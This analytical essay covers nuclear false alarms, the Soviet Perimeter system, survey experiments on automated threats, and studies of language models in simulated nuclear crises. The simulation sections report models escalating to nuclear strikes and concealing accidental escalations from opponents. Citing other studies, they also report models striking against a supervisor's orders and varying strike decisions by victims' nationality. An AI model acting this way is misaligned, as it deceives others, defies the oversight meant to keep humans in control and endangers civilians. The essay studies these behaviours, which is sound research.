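Petrov, who popular accounts say saved the world, had no power to launch anything. He deserves credit for contradicting a computer under great pressure, but at least three levels of command stood between him and a decision, and any of them might have recognised the error. The Soviet Union had also built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. If it still followed that plan in 1983, a satellite alarm could at most have led the General Staff to send a preliminary command that made the missiles ready for retaliation, and they would not have launched until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

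Blair (2014) disputes this, writing that the Soviets followed the Americans in adopting launch on warning. If he is right, a confirmation from Petrov could have reached frightened leaders who had only minutes to act. How dangerous that night was therefore depends on Soviet launch procedures, which specialists still argue about.

### Patriot crews in Iraq

Petrov had several minutes to decide and a reason to doubt his computer. American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had less time and less reason for doubt. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery was still waiting for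 some of its communications equipment. On 2 April another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after operators mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile.

People were supervising the system in both cases. British investigators found that training had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, which encourages automation bias. A crew whose only information comes from the system can't correct the system's mistakes, even if it has the authority to do so.

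Patriot's designers built it for heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired few missiles, while allied aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions, so nearly everything the radars detected was friendly. Under those conditions, even a small error rate can make allies a large share of the apparent threats.

### How much an alarm should change anyone's mind

The same arithmetic applies to nuclear warning. Let *a* be the chance of an attack in a given hour, *d* the chance that a sensor detects an attack, and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm in an hour without one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm means an attack is

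*da* / (*da* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 1 in 10 million, *d* is 99% and *f* is 1 in 10,000. Ten million hours, or about 1,140 years, would contain on average one attack and about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 0.1% of alarms would indicate a real attack, even though the sensor detects nearly every attack.

Suppose a second sensor also detects 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 1,000. In the same ten million hours, it would confirm about one false alarm and, almost certainly, the one attack. A confirmed alarm is therefore about as likely to be true as false. In a crisis that makes an attack a hundred times more likely, the chance of an attack is about 9% after an alarm from the first sensor and 99% after the second confirms it.

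| Chance of an attack in a given hour | One sensor raises an alarm | A second sensor confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 99% |

A second sensor also helps if it has detected nothing by the time it should have detected an attack. In a crisis, this lowers the probability that the alarm is real from 9% to about 0.1%. The officers in June 1980 were in this position, so they could have been nearly certain that the alarm was false even if relations with Moscow had been much worse.

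All of this depends on how often the second sensor makes the same mistake as the first. If a shared fault makes the second sensor confirm 1 false alarm in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, a confirmed alarm in an ordinary hour has only a 9% chance of being a real attack. Engineers can use old recordings and tests to study how often the two sensors make the same mistake.

They can't measure the chance of an attack in the same way. The United States has lived within range of Soviet or Russian missiles for about 65 years, or some 570,000 hours, without a nuclear attack. Even if the chance had stayed constant, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 190,000 per hour. The rates in the top three rows of the table fit the record equally well, but the probability that a confirmed alarm means a real attack ranges from 9% to 91% across them. The record for crises is far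 shorter, and nobody knows whether a given crisis multiplies the risk by ten or by a thousand.

A person also has to start from a prior, and Petrov's was that wars don't begin with five missiles. The designers of an automated system would have to write down its prior, which at least lets other people criticise it. They would also have to decide whether the prior probability of an attack should rise with political tension. If it doesn't, the system may dismiss a real attack in a crisis, but raising it will make the system most likely to accept false alarms when acting on them is most dangerous. September 1983 was a tense month, and a system that accounted for this might have given more weight to the false alarm caused by reflected sunlight.

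### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system relied on different evidence. Its sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, which are much harder to mistake than a distant missile launch. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and designers. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, who checked key details with American officials, and Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, give the fullest accounts of these steps:

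1. **Activation.** In a crisis the General Staff sends a message to a special radio station. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it allows the station to act without further orders.
2. **Detecting explosions.** Instruments look for signs of nuclear blasts. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, lists ground tremors, light and sudden rises in air pressure.
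3. **Checking for leaders.** The system tests its links to the General Staff. If they work and there are no further signs of attack for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it assumes that somebody in charge is alive and shuts down. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.
4. **The officers act.** A small crew, three people in Beudot's account, takes the remaining steps by hand.
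5. **Command missiles.** Rockets carrying radio transmitters take off and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order to fire. The nuclear missiles then launch without any action by their own crews.

In an exercise of the last step on 13 November 1984, a rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan. The missile launched 40 minutes after the rocket and flew towards Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East. American intelligence watched the exercise but did not at first understand it.

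Accounts disagree about the officers' role in Perimeter. Blair writes that they only had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", which would have made the system effectively automatic. According to a 2012 profile in West Hawaii Today of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system, they might have had to decide whether to retaliate. That would have kept a human in the loop, but the officers would have known little beyond what the system had detected, which was that bombs had gone off and nobody in Moscow was answering. They could still have refused to fire, and would not have needed a sensor reading to do so.

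Soviet planners also drew up plans for a fully automatic version without the officers, but rejected them because they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers, according to a speaker quoted in Daily Kos (2009). The speaker calls this rejected version "Dead Hand", though many writers use that name for Perimeter itself. If the account is right, a government that had a strong motive to automate, because it feared losing its leaders in a first strike, still chose to keep people in the system.

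### Whether Perimeter made war less likely

Yarynich and another of Thompson's Russian sources said Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who receives a warning of attack and fears dying before he can respond is under pressure to launch immediately. Perimeter lets him switch it on and wait instead. If the warning is false, no bombs explode and the system does not launch, and if it is true, the retaliation goes ahead without him. Winnefeld's delayed-response plan for the United States relies on the same logic.

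None of the false alarms of 1960, 1979, 1980 or 1983 would have set off Perimeter's blast sensors. This is a large advantage over an American dead hand that acts on warning, before anything has exploded. But Perimeter could not protect missiles in their silos, so leaders who wanted to save those missiles would still have had a reason to fire early. There is also no public evidence that Perimeter helped a Soviet leader stay calm in a crisis.

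It also introduced a new risk, because a single nuclear explosion near Moscow could defeat both the blast sensors and the check for contact. The explosion could set off the sensors and cut the cables while the country's leaders were alive somewhere else. An accident or a limited attack might cause such an explosion after the system had been switched on, and the response would be a massive salvo. Blair judged that the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis.

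The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Yarynich called this "utter stupidity", because a threat of retaliation can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. Secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who did know about it, but in that case it did little to deter Washington.

Blair reported in 1993 that Russia was still modernising Perimeter and keeping it on alert. Thompson described it as active in 2009, and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* cautiously repeated the claim. In 2012, the National Security Archive said only that it may have been operational as late as the early 1990s. Outsiders can't inspect the system, and these accounts don't establish how much of the Soviet design survives or what its officers can now decide.

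### The failures nobody could have recorded

A short run of correctly dismissed alarms is weak evidence that officers are reliable, and survivorship bias weakens it further. If officers had failed in one of these cases and a nuclear war had followed, few people would be left to study the record. Anyone able to study it will therefore probably find no such failures, whether the officers' true failure rate was 1% or 20%. The clean record is still some evidence of reliability, because a false alarm could have led to a limited war that many people survived, but it is weaker evidence than the same record would be in aviation or medicine.

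Secrecy also distorts the list of known false alarms. Brown wanted the faults of 1980 fixed with "a minimum of publicity". An earlier failure of the same equipment, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and the public did not learn of it until 2012. Much less information is available about Soviet false alarms, though the Soviets apparently had their own training-tape accident in the 1970s. Frightening alarms are more likely to become famous, so the published cases probably make a typical false alarm look more dangerous than it was. Survivorship bias works in the other direction, making the worst outcomes look less likely.

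Crews could also fail by dismissing a real attack, but a record of false alarms can't show whether they would. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause crews to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater noted the confusion in the command posts in June 1980 after officers had decided the data were false, and asked whether the same crews could have coped if a real attack had followed.

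## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The historical record contains many false alarms but no decision to fire a nuclear weapon at another nuclear power. Since 2024, researchers have simulated such decisions by having language models play national leaders in invented crises. In some of these games, the models use nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945. How worrying this is depends on the rules of the game and on the job a government would give a model.

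A language model in a crisis simulation has learned from human writing, rather than from millions of scored practice games as AlphaZero did. Most developers also train their models on people's ratings of the answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model can use earlier turns of the same game, but playing doesn't change its internal numbers, so nothing carries over to the next game. The simulations therefore don't provide the practice that Lowther and McGiffin said was missing.

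### How Payne's tournament worked

For *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Payne had Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play against each other. Each pair played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

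Both sides went through the same steps on every turn:

1. The model assessed the situation, its opponent's honesty and its own skill at prediction.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced a signal, meaning what it claimed it would do.
4. It chose an action, which could differ from the signal.
5. The game revealed both actions together, so neither side could react to the other's move until the next turn.

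The menu had 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne adapted it from the "escalation ladder" of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who described a crisis as a series of increasingly dangerous steps. Each action had a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models received only written descriptions. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a five-point lead in territory won the game.

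The game also included accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, which starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced was told that the change was accidental.

### What the 95% counts

News coverage of the tournament concentrated on the share of games with tactical nuclear use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one tactical nuclear detonation in 20 of the 21 matches. Payne writes that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use, but he counts any action scored 450 or more. The actions at 450, 575 and 725 are nuclear strikes, while those at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities. A state that went straight to such a threat would therefore count as having used a tactical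 weapon.

This probably affects only a few games. Payne records three cases in which a state made one of these threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If that count is right, a weapon went off in at least 17 of the 21 games (81%). Some of those explosions may have been accidents, since the totals seem to record the action that occurred rather than the one the model chose. Confusingly, 95% is also the share of games in which both sides made at least a nuclear signal.

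| Share of each model's games that reached | Nuclear signal (125 or more) | "Tactical use" (450 or more) | Threat to cities (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it only once. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a scenario in which intelligence reports warned that the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. In one game it chose a final warning, and the game moved that up one step. In the other it chose several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the game moved them up three steps, the most the rules allow. Payne makes this clear in his main text, but in several footnotes he still describes all-out war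 as GPT-5.2's choice.

A game counts towards these percentages even if a model went that high only once. Payne lists 28 actions of 450 or more that were followed by another turn, so the opponent's response could be measured. Others came on the last turn of a game, which adds at most two per game, or 42 in all. So between 28 and 70 of the 658 decisions, or roughly 4% to 11%, were at this level. That is still a very high rate for a decision that no government has made since 1945.

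### Deadlines

Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight deadline games. It reached 450 or more in only one of the four games without a deadline, but in all eight of the deadline games. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline against other models and lost four of its six deadline games.

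In one contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose a tactical strike and won.

Twelve games is a small sample, but this pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in nine of the 12 games, including all eight with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference and those nine games were a random selection from the 12, they would include all eight deadline games only about 2% of the time.

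A more serious problem is that the deadline games also used different stories. One included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In another, the model's government faced a coup and "all options must be considered". The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, and none of the 21 games combined an open-ended game's story with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He reports that in early rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when told that it had to strike first to survive, but he gives no figures. Running each scenario a few hundred times with and without a deadline would be inexpensive and would separate the two effects.

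Even a clean result would need careful interpretation, because the simulation ends at the deadline. A state that fires a nuclear weapon on turn 15 of 15 never faces retaliation, whereas for a real president with six minutes to decide, the war would continue after the decision. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have judged it cautious and been badly wrong about how it behaved in games with deadlines.

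### Games that punish concessions

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model ever chose one. The mildest action the models chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of decisions. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

The rules partly explain this, because they made concessions a poor strategy. The side that chose the higher action gained territory, always at the other's expense. The scenario texts also included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or invite new challenges. Payne's rules have little that corresponds to *C*, the loss from a disaster in the two-state crisis game described earlier. Nuclear strikes weakened both sides' forces, but losing a city did not reduce a side's territory, and the game ended in mutual destruction only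 if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn.

However, the rules can't explain why the models differed. In the scenario about alliances, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and finished in 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, the game lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons, even though one side slowly lost ground throughout.

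Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back off. After an action at the nuclear level, the other side de-escalated 25% of the time. For actions of 450 or more, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. These results are weak evidence about deterrence between states, because an opponent that gave way would have lost territory, and one that matched the threat risked much less than a real government would.

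Accidental escalations occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider revealing these accidents, but none ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Claude wrote that its opponent's ignorance might give it cover for a deliberate escalation. A government that had fired a missile by mistake would have a very strong reason to say so at once. In the tournament, looking reckless could win territory, so the models' silence may again be a result of the game's rules.

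Payne suggests that the models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or that they learned from Cold War books that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He also raises the possibility that the human taboo against nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, because no crisis has yet tested it hard enough. His games can't distinguish between these explanations. The models wrote down their reasons, and Payne (2026) says in *Shall we play a game?* that he wanted to learn why they acted as well as what they did. But the reasons they wrote may not be what produced their actions. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did nothing about it.

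### The same model, asked one question

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, which Jensen and colleagues first posted in August 2026, drops most game elements, including territory to win and further turns. In one scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal. The model can recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

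The table shows the results for the 76 scenarios about escalation. Recommendations to threaten or use conventional force make up the remainder.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts with the same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
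| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 58% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. In the benchmark, it recommended using a nuclear weapon less than once in 10,000 answers. A model that kept to that rate through 40 turns would use one in about 0.4% of games. But in Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 deliberately chose nuclear strikes in at least two of its eight deadline games. The running score, the deadline, the opponent's moves and the wording of the scenario must account for most of the difference. Each study measured GPT-5.2 only in its own setting, and a model advising a government would be in a different one.

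The models' recommendations also depend on which country is making the decision. Jensen and colleagues varied the country, using real states, and kept the rest of the text the same. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when the state was North Korea, 20% when it was Pakistan and under 10% when it was the United States. The benchmark can't be used to determine whether this reflects prejudice learned from training text or sound knowledge of strategy, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Either way, results from invented states, such as Payne's, may not carry over to real ones.

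Changes in wording had smaller effects. The researchers added one sentence describing the situation as a threat to national survival and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Together, the two sentences raised the rate of nuclear threats and strikes by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

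The models' recommendations on nuclear use also varied between repeated runs. On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some of its five runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek the figure was 42%. A staff officer who consulted such a model once would have no way of knowing that it might recommend the opposite if asked again. Greater consistency didn't necessarily mean greater restraint, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

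The benchmark's weakness is its narrow choices. A real adviser could suggest calling the other government, consulting allies or waiting for better information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Most of the alternatives they proposed combined or qualified the listed options, for example by pairing diplomacy with a threat held in reserve.

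### Instructions that calm a model

Wording can make a model more aggressive. Elbaum, a computer scientist, and Panter, his colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, used an older war game to test whether wording can also make a model less aggressive.

Rivera and colleagues had built that game for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), the study that first drew wide attention to the problem. Eight simulated nations, all run by the same model, chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The researchers tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and all of them escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern. Most of the models took violent or nuclear actions, though rarely. GPT-4-Base, the only model without RLHF, escalated most. This fits Payne's guess that RLHF made GPT-5.2 cautious until it faced a deadline,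 though he can't check this from outside OpenAI.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had Mistral-7B, a small model, play the version of the game that begins in peacetime. They changed the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, and added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. Any user could make either change. They ran each version ten times and scored every action on a scale from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack.

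| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Added a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Told the model to think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The model took about six nuclear actions across all ten runs with the original instructions, and none when told to think about de-escalation. One or two bad runs could have produced all of those actions, so the fall in the average score is better evidence of the instruction's effect than the drop to zero nuclear actions.

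Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. They chose Mistral-7B because it had little safety training and so should have been hard to restrain. That expectation is reasonable, but they tested no other model. A model that follows an instruction to calm down may also follow an instruction to be tough just as readily, and the official writing the instructions in a crisis may want to look strong.

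Their score also rewards restraint regardless of what a nation gives up. They note that the game doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so a nation that gave up everything without a fight would score very well. Payne's game has the opposite bias, since restraint nearly always lost. A government would want a model that avoids nuclear war but doesn't surrender whenever a rival threatens it, and neither score measures that.

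### How quickly the results age

Developers replace their models every few months, so most of these studies describe models that already have successors. Rivera and colleagues used models from 2023. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that covered 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering. Better reasoning did not remove the danger, and in some simulations models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. For anyone considering delegating authority, this disobedience is more troubling than aggression, because keeping a human in the loop depends on the machine waiting for that person's decision.

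*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a blog post from November, informally tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5. It put them in charge of a country whose enemy was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians. They could prevent this only by destroying a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 0 of 32 runs when those civilians were American, 21 when they came from a fictional country, and 27 when they were Chinese. The strike wasn't described as nuclear, and 32 runs of one scenario are weak evidence of how a model would act in a real crisis. But the gap between 0 and 27 is far too large to be chance, and it is consistent with the benchmark's finding about countries. Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation, didn't show the pattern, so a model's behavior can't be reliably predicted even from that of a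 closely related model.

### Evidence about models or about war

People who play computer strategy games often fire nuclear weapons, and nobody treats this as evidence of what they would do as president. A language model in a simulation also has nothing at stake, and phrases such as "State Alpha" may lead it to produce the kind of text people write about games. On this view, the studies are evidence about language models but not about war.

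One way to test the objection is to have people play the same game, since they also know that nobody will die. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared the choices of national security experts with those of language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that models can be more aggressive. Both note that the models' choices shifted with the scenario. Fictional stakes can't fully explain any difference, because the experts faced them too. Nobody has published a similar comparison for Payne's tournament, so it is unknown whether human players would also have used nuclear weapons under rules that reward it. Jensen and colleagues list the lack of human answers among the benchmark's limitations.

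How much this objection matters depends on what the results are for. One of Payne's aims is to learn about deterrence by using models in place of human leaders. The objection is very strong for that purpose, and he accepts that simulations must first be calibrated against human reasoning. His other aim is to find out how models behave before officials start relying on them. Defenders of these games reasonably argue that if a model is going to recommend options to a leader, the leader's staff need to know its tendencies, however little they resemble a human's. Scale AI, which built the benchmark with CSIS, takes this position in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). The company opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions but wants to know how models behave before anyone uses them to inform real decisions.

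That answer justifies testing models, but it doesn't make these tests good predictors. A government would give its model secret intelligence, military doctrine and its own instructions, and any of these could change the output as much as a deadline changed GPT-5.2's. Jensen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test the complete system that officials would use. Researchers also don't agree on what drives the escalation they have seen. League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, and titled their paper *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know*.

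None of the studies measured how people respond to a model's advice. A recommendation to make a nuclear threat would do little harm if the president's advisers rejected it as absurd. It would matter much more if they trusted the model, or if the recommendation made an extreme option seem normal. Jensen and colleagues raise the possibility that such advice could make nuclear threats seem normal, since every model they tested recommended threats far more often than nuclear use. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give people the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions.

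## Survey experiments on automated threats and trust in machines

Lowther and McGiffin want an automated system mainly to guarantee retaliation. A second possible reason to build one, from bargaining theory, is that automation could make an otherwise unbelievable threat credible. Researchers have tested this idea in surveys of politicians and the public, and have run similar experiments on whether people notice when a machine gives them bad advice.

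### Threats that nobody can call off

The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, used the sale of a house to show how a buyer can gain by giving up some of his own freedom. The seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, so he has no reason to believe that the buyer will refuse to go above $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller sees the bet, he can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

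If a state threatens a nuclear-armed rival and the rival crosses the line anyway, the state would do better to let the matter go, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. The rival can work this out and may ignore the threat. But if a machine will launch regardless of what its owner then prefers, the rival has to decide whether to set it off. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on coercion, Schelling explained that this is attractive because a rival who understands that the state can no longer hold back should stay behind the line, so the state never has to carry out its threat.

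The threat can deter the rival even if a launch isn't certain. Suppose the rival gains 1 if it crosses the line and there is no launch, and loses 100 if there is one. If the chance of a launch is *q*, crossing the line is worth (1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 1 − 101*q* on average, which is negative once *q* exceeds about 1%.

An automated threat works as well for an aggressor as for a defender. A dead hand normally threatens retaliation for a nuclear attack, but its owner could also invade a small country and set the machine to launch if anyone came to that country's aid.

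However, Schelling calls such a commitment "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. If the buyer keeps his bet secret, the seller will hold out for $19,000 and the sale will fall through. The Soviet Union gave up the benefit of commitment by keeping Perimeter secret.

Schelling points out two further weaknesses. The seller can pay the third person to cancel the bet, just as a threatened state could press the machine's owner to switch it off. The buyer and seller might also each make a bet before hearing about the other's, which would make a sale impossible. Likewise, two states that automated incompatible threats at the same time would have committed themselves to a war that neither wanted.

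### An invasion of Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, summarise experiments on whether automation makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting any data. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024.

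All respondents first read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there, but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a version in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. This threat had an ordinary form, in which people decide whether to launch, and an automated form, in which an AI system will launch by itself if Russian sensors detect NATO's missiles or aircraft. Each member of the public read one form, and the MPs read both in random order.

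Explicit threats worked better than the vague warning. In the first public study, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened rose from 35% to 56%, and support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. When the threat was automated instead of leaving the decision to Putin, respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the share who strongly opposed intervening was 20% instead of 11%.

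The wording of that first study favoured automation, because one group was told that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision and the other was told that Putin could still choose. Schwartz and Horowitz removed both statements from the second study. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to intervene was no longer statistically significant.

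The MPs were harder to move:

| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Explicit threat, people decide | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to intervening, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of a mistaken nuclear launch if NATO stays out | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the vague warning, they made the public see Russia as more threatening, and made people more willing to raise military spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to strengthen all three reactions, but it had no significant effect on any of them. They suggest this is because the explicit threat had already pushed the answers close to the ends of the scales.

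### Backing down without believing

The MPs' answers don't fit Schelling's theory well. MPs were about nine percentage points less willing to support intervention when the threat was automated than when people would decide, but they did not find the automated threat more believable. Their estimates of the probability of nuclear use differed by only about half a point, which could easily be chance.

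Nine percentage points is about ten of the 117 MPs. The reported p-value of about 0.01 implies that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 percentage points. On the full seven-point scale, the effect was 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.04. The researchers seem to have tested only whether the difference was greater than zero. Testing for an effect in either direction would roughly double the second p-value to 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

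Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have made the same best guess about both threats but felt less sure of it for the automated one, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if a machine was involved. The first explanation requires MPs to dislike uncertainty itself, since someone who weighed outcomes only by their probabilities would treat a 39% estimate the same however sure they were of it. The experiment tested neither explanation. Even in the first public study, greater belief in the threat accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to intervene.

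A threat gives its target a reason to obey only if obeying is safer than disobeying. In the first public study, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch after NATO intervened by about 12 points, but it also raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch if NATO stayed out by about 13. If the two answers are comparable, automation made Russia look more dangerous without making obeying look any safer relative to disobeying. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might still help the threatening state by making its target more anxious to end the crisis. That would be a good reason to back down if Russia then switched the machine off, but Putin doesn't promise to do so in the scenario.

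### Bluffing about a machine

Respondents also had information that real governments would lack. They read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a commitment that respondents knew to be real.

In 1959, Nikita Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, an American diplomat, that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically". Schelling notes that Khrushchev may not have had missiles to fire at Washington at the time. Schelling also thought the United States would find it hard to convince anyone of such a threat, because Moscow would expect the Americans to find some way to offer one more chance.

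A state that had automated its launch decision would struggle to prove it. It would be unlikely to show anyone its source code, for fear of revealing a weakness. Even if it did, a rival's inspectors couldn't be sure that the same program would still be running the next day. A test launch would show that the machine can fire a missile, but not that nobody can stop it. The state would also have a strong reason to keep a hidden off switch, which would preserve the threat while reducing the risk of an accident. A rival who expects a hidden switch has less reason to believe the threat.

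If a false claim of automation is exactly as persuasive as an ordinary explicit threat, and people think half of all claims of automation are false, the 12-point effect on belief falls to about 6 points.

Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a claim doesn't need to be certain to make a rival cautious. Leaders who announce that a system is active stake their reputations on it, and a ruler known to distrust his officers might plausibly prefer a machine. Spies or intercepted messages might also confirm the claim. These arguments are reasonable, but the MPs found automation no more believable even when the text assured them that it was real. A claim they had to judge for themselves would probably have persuaded them less.

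### From a questionnaire to a prime minister

In survey experiments, politicians usually respond in the same direction as the public. Here the public thought automation made a launch much more likely and the MPs did not, so the public results are a poor guide to how leaders would react. The MPs' answers are a better guide, but few MPs will ever decide whether Britain goes to war. They answered alone, without secret intelligence and with no lives at stake. A prime minister could call Moscow, consult Washington, or look for a response that wouldn't trigger the machine. They might also be exhausted and frightened, and a survey can't measure how fear would affect their judgement.

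The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at more than 34% even after the vague warning, yet many supported intervening, which is a reason to interpret their answers cautiously. They may have valued the promise to defend Estonia enough to accept that risk, or they may not have treated the 34% as a real risk. Their answers in a real crisis could be very different depending on which is true.

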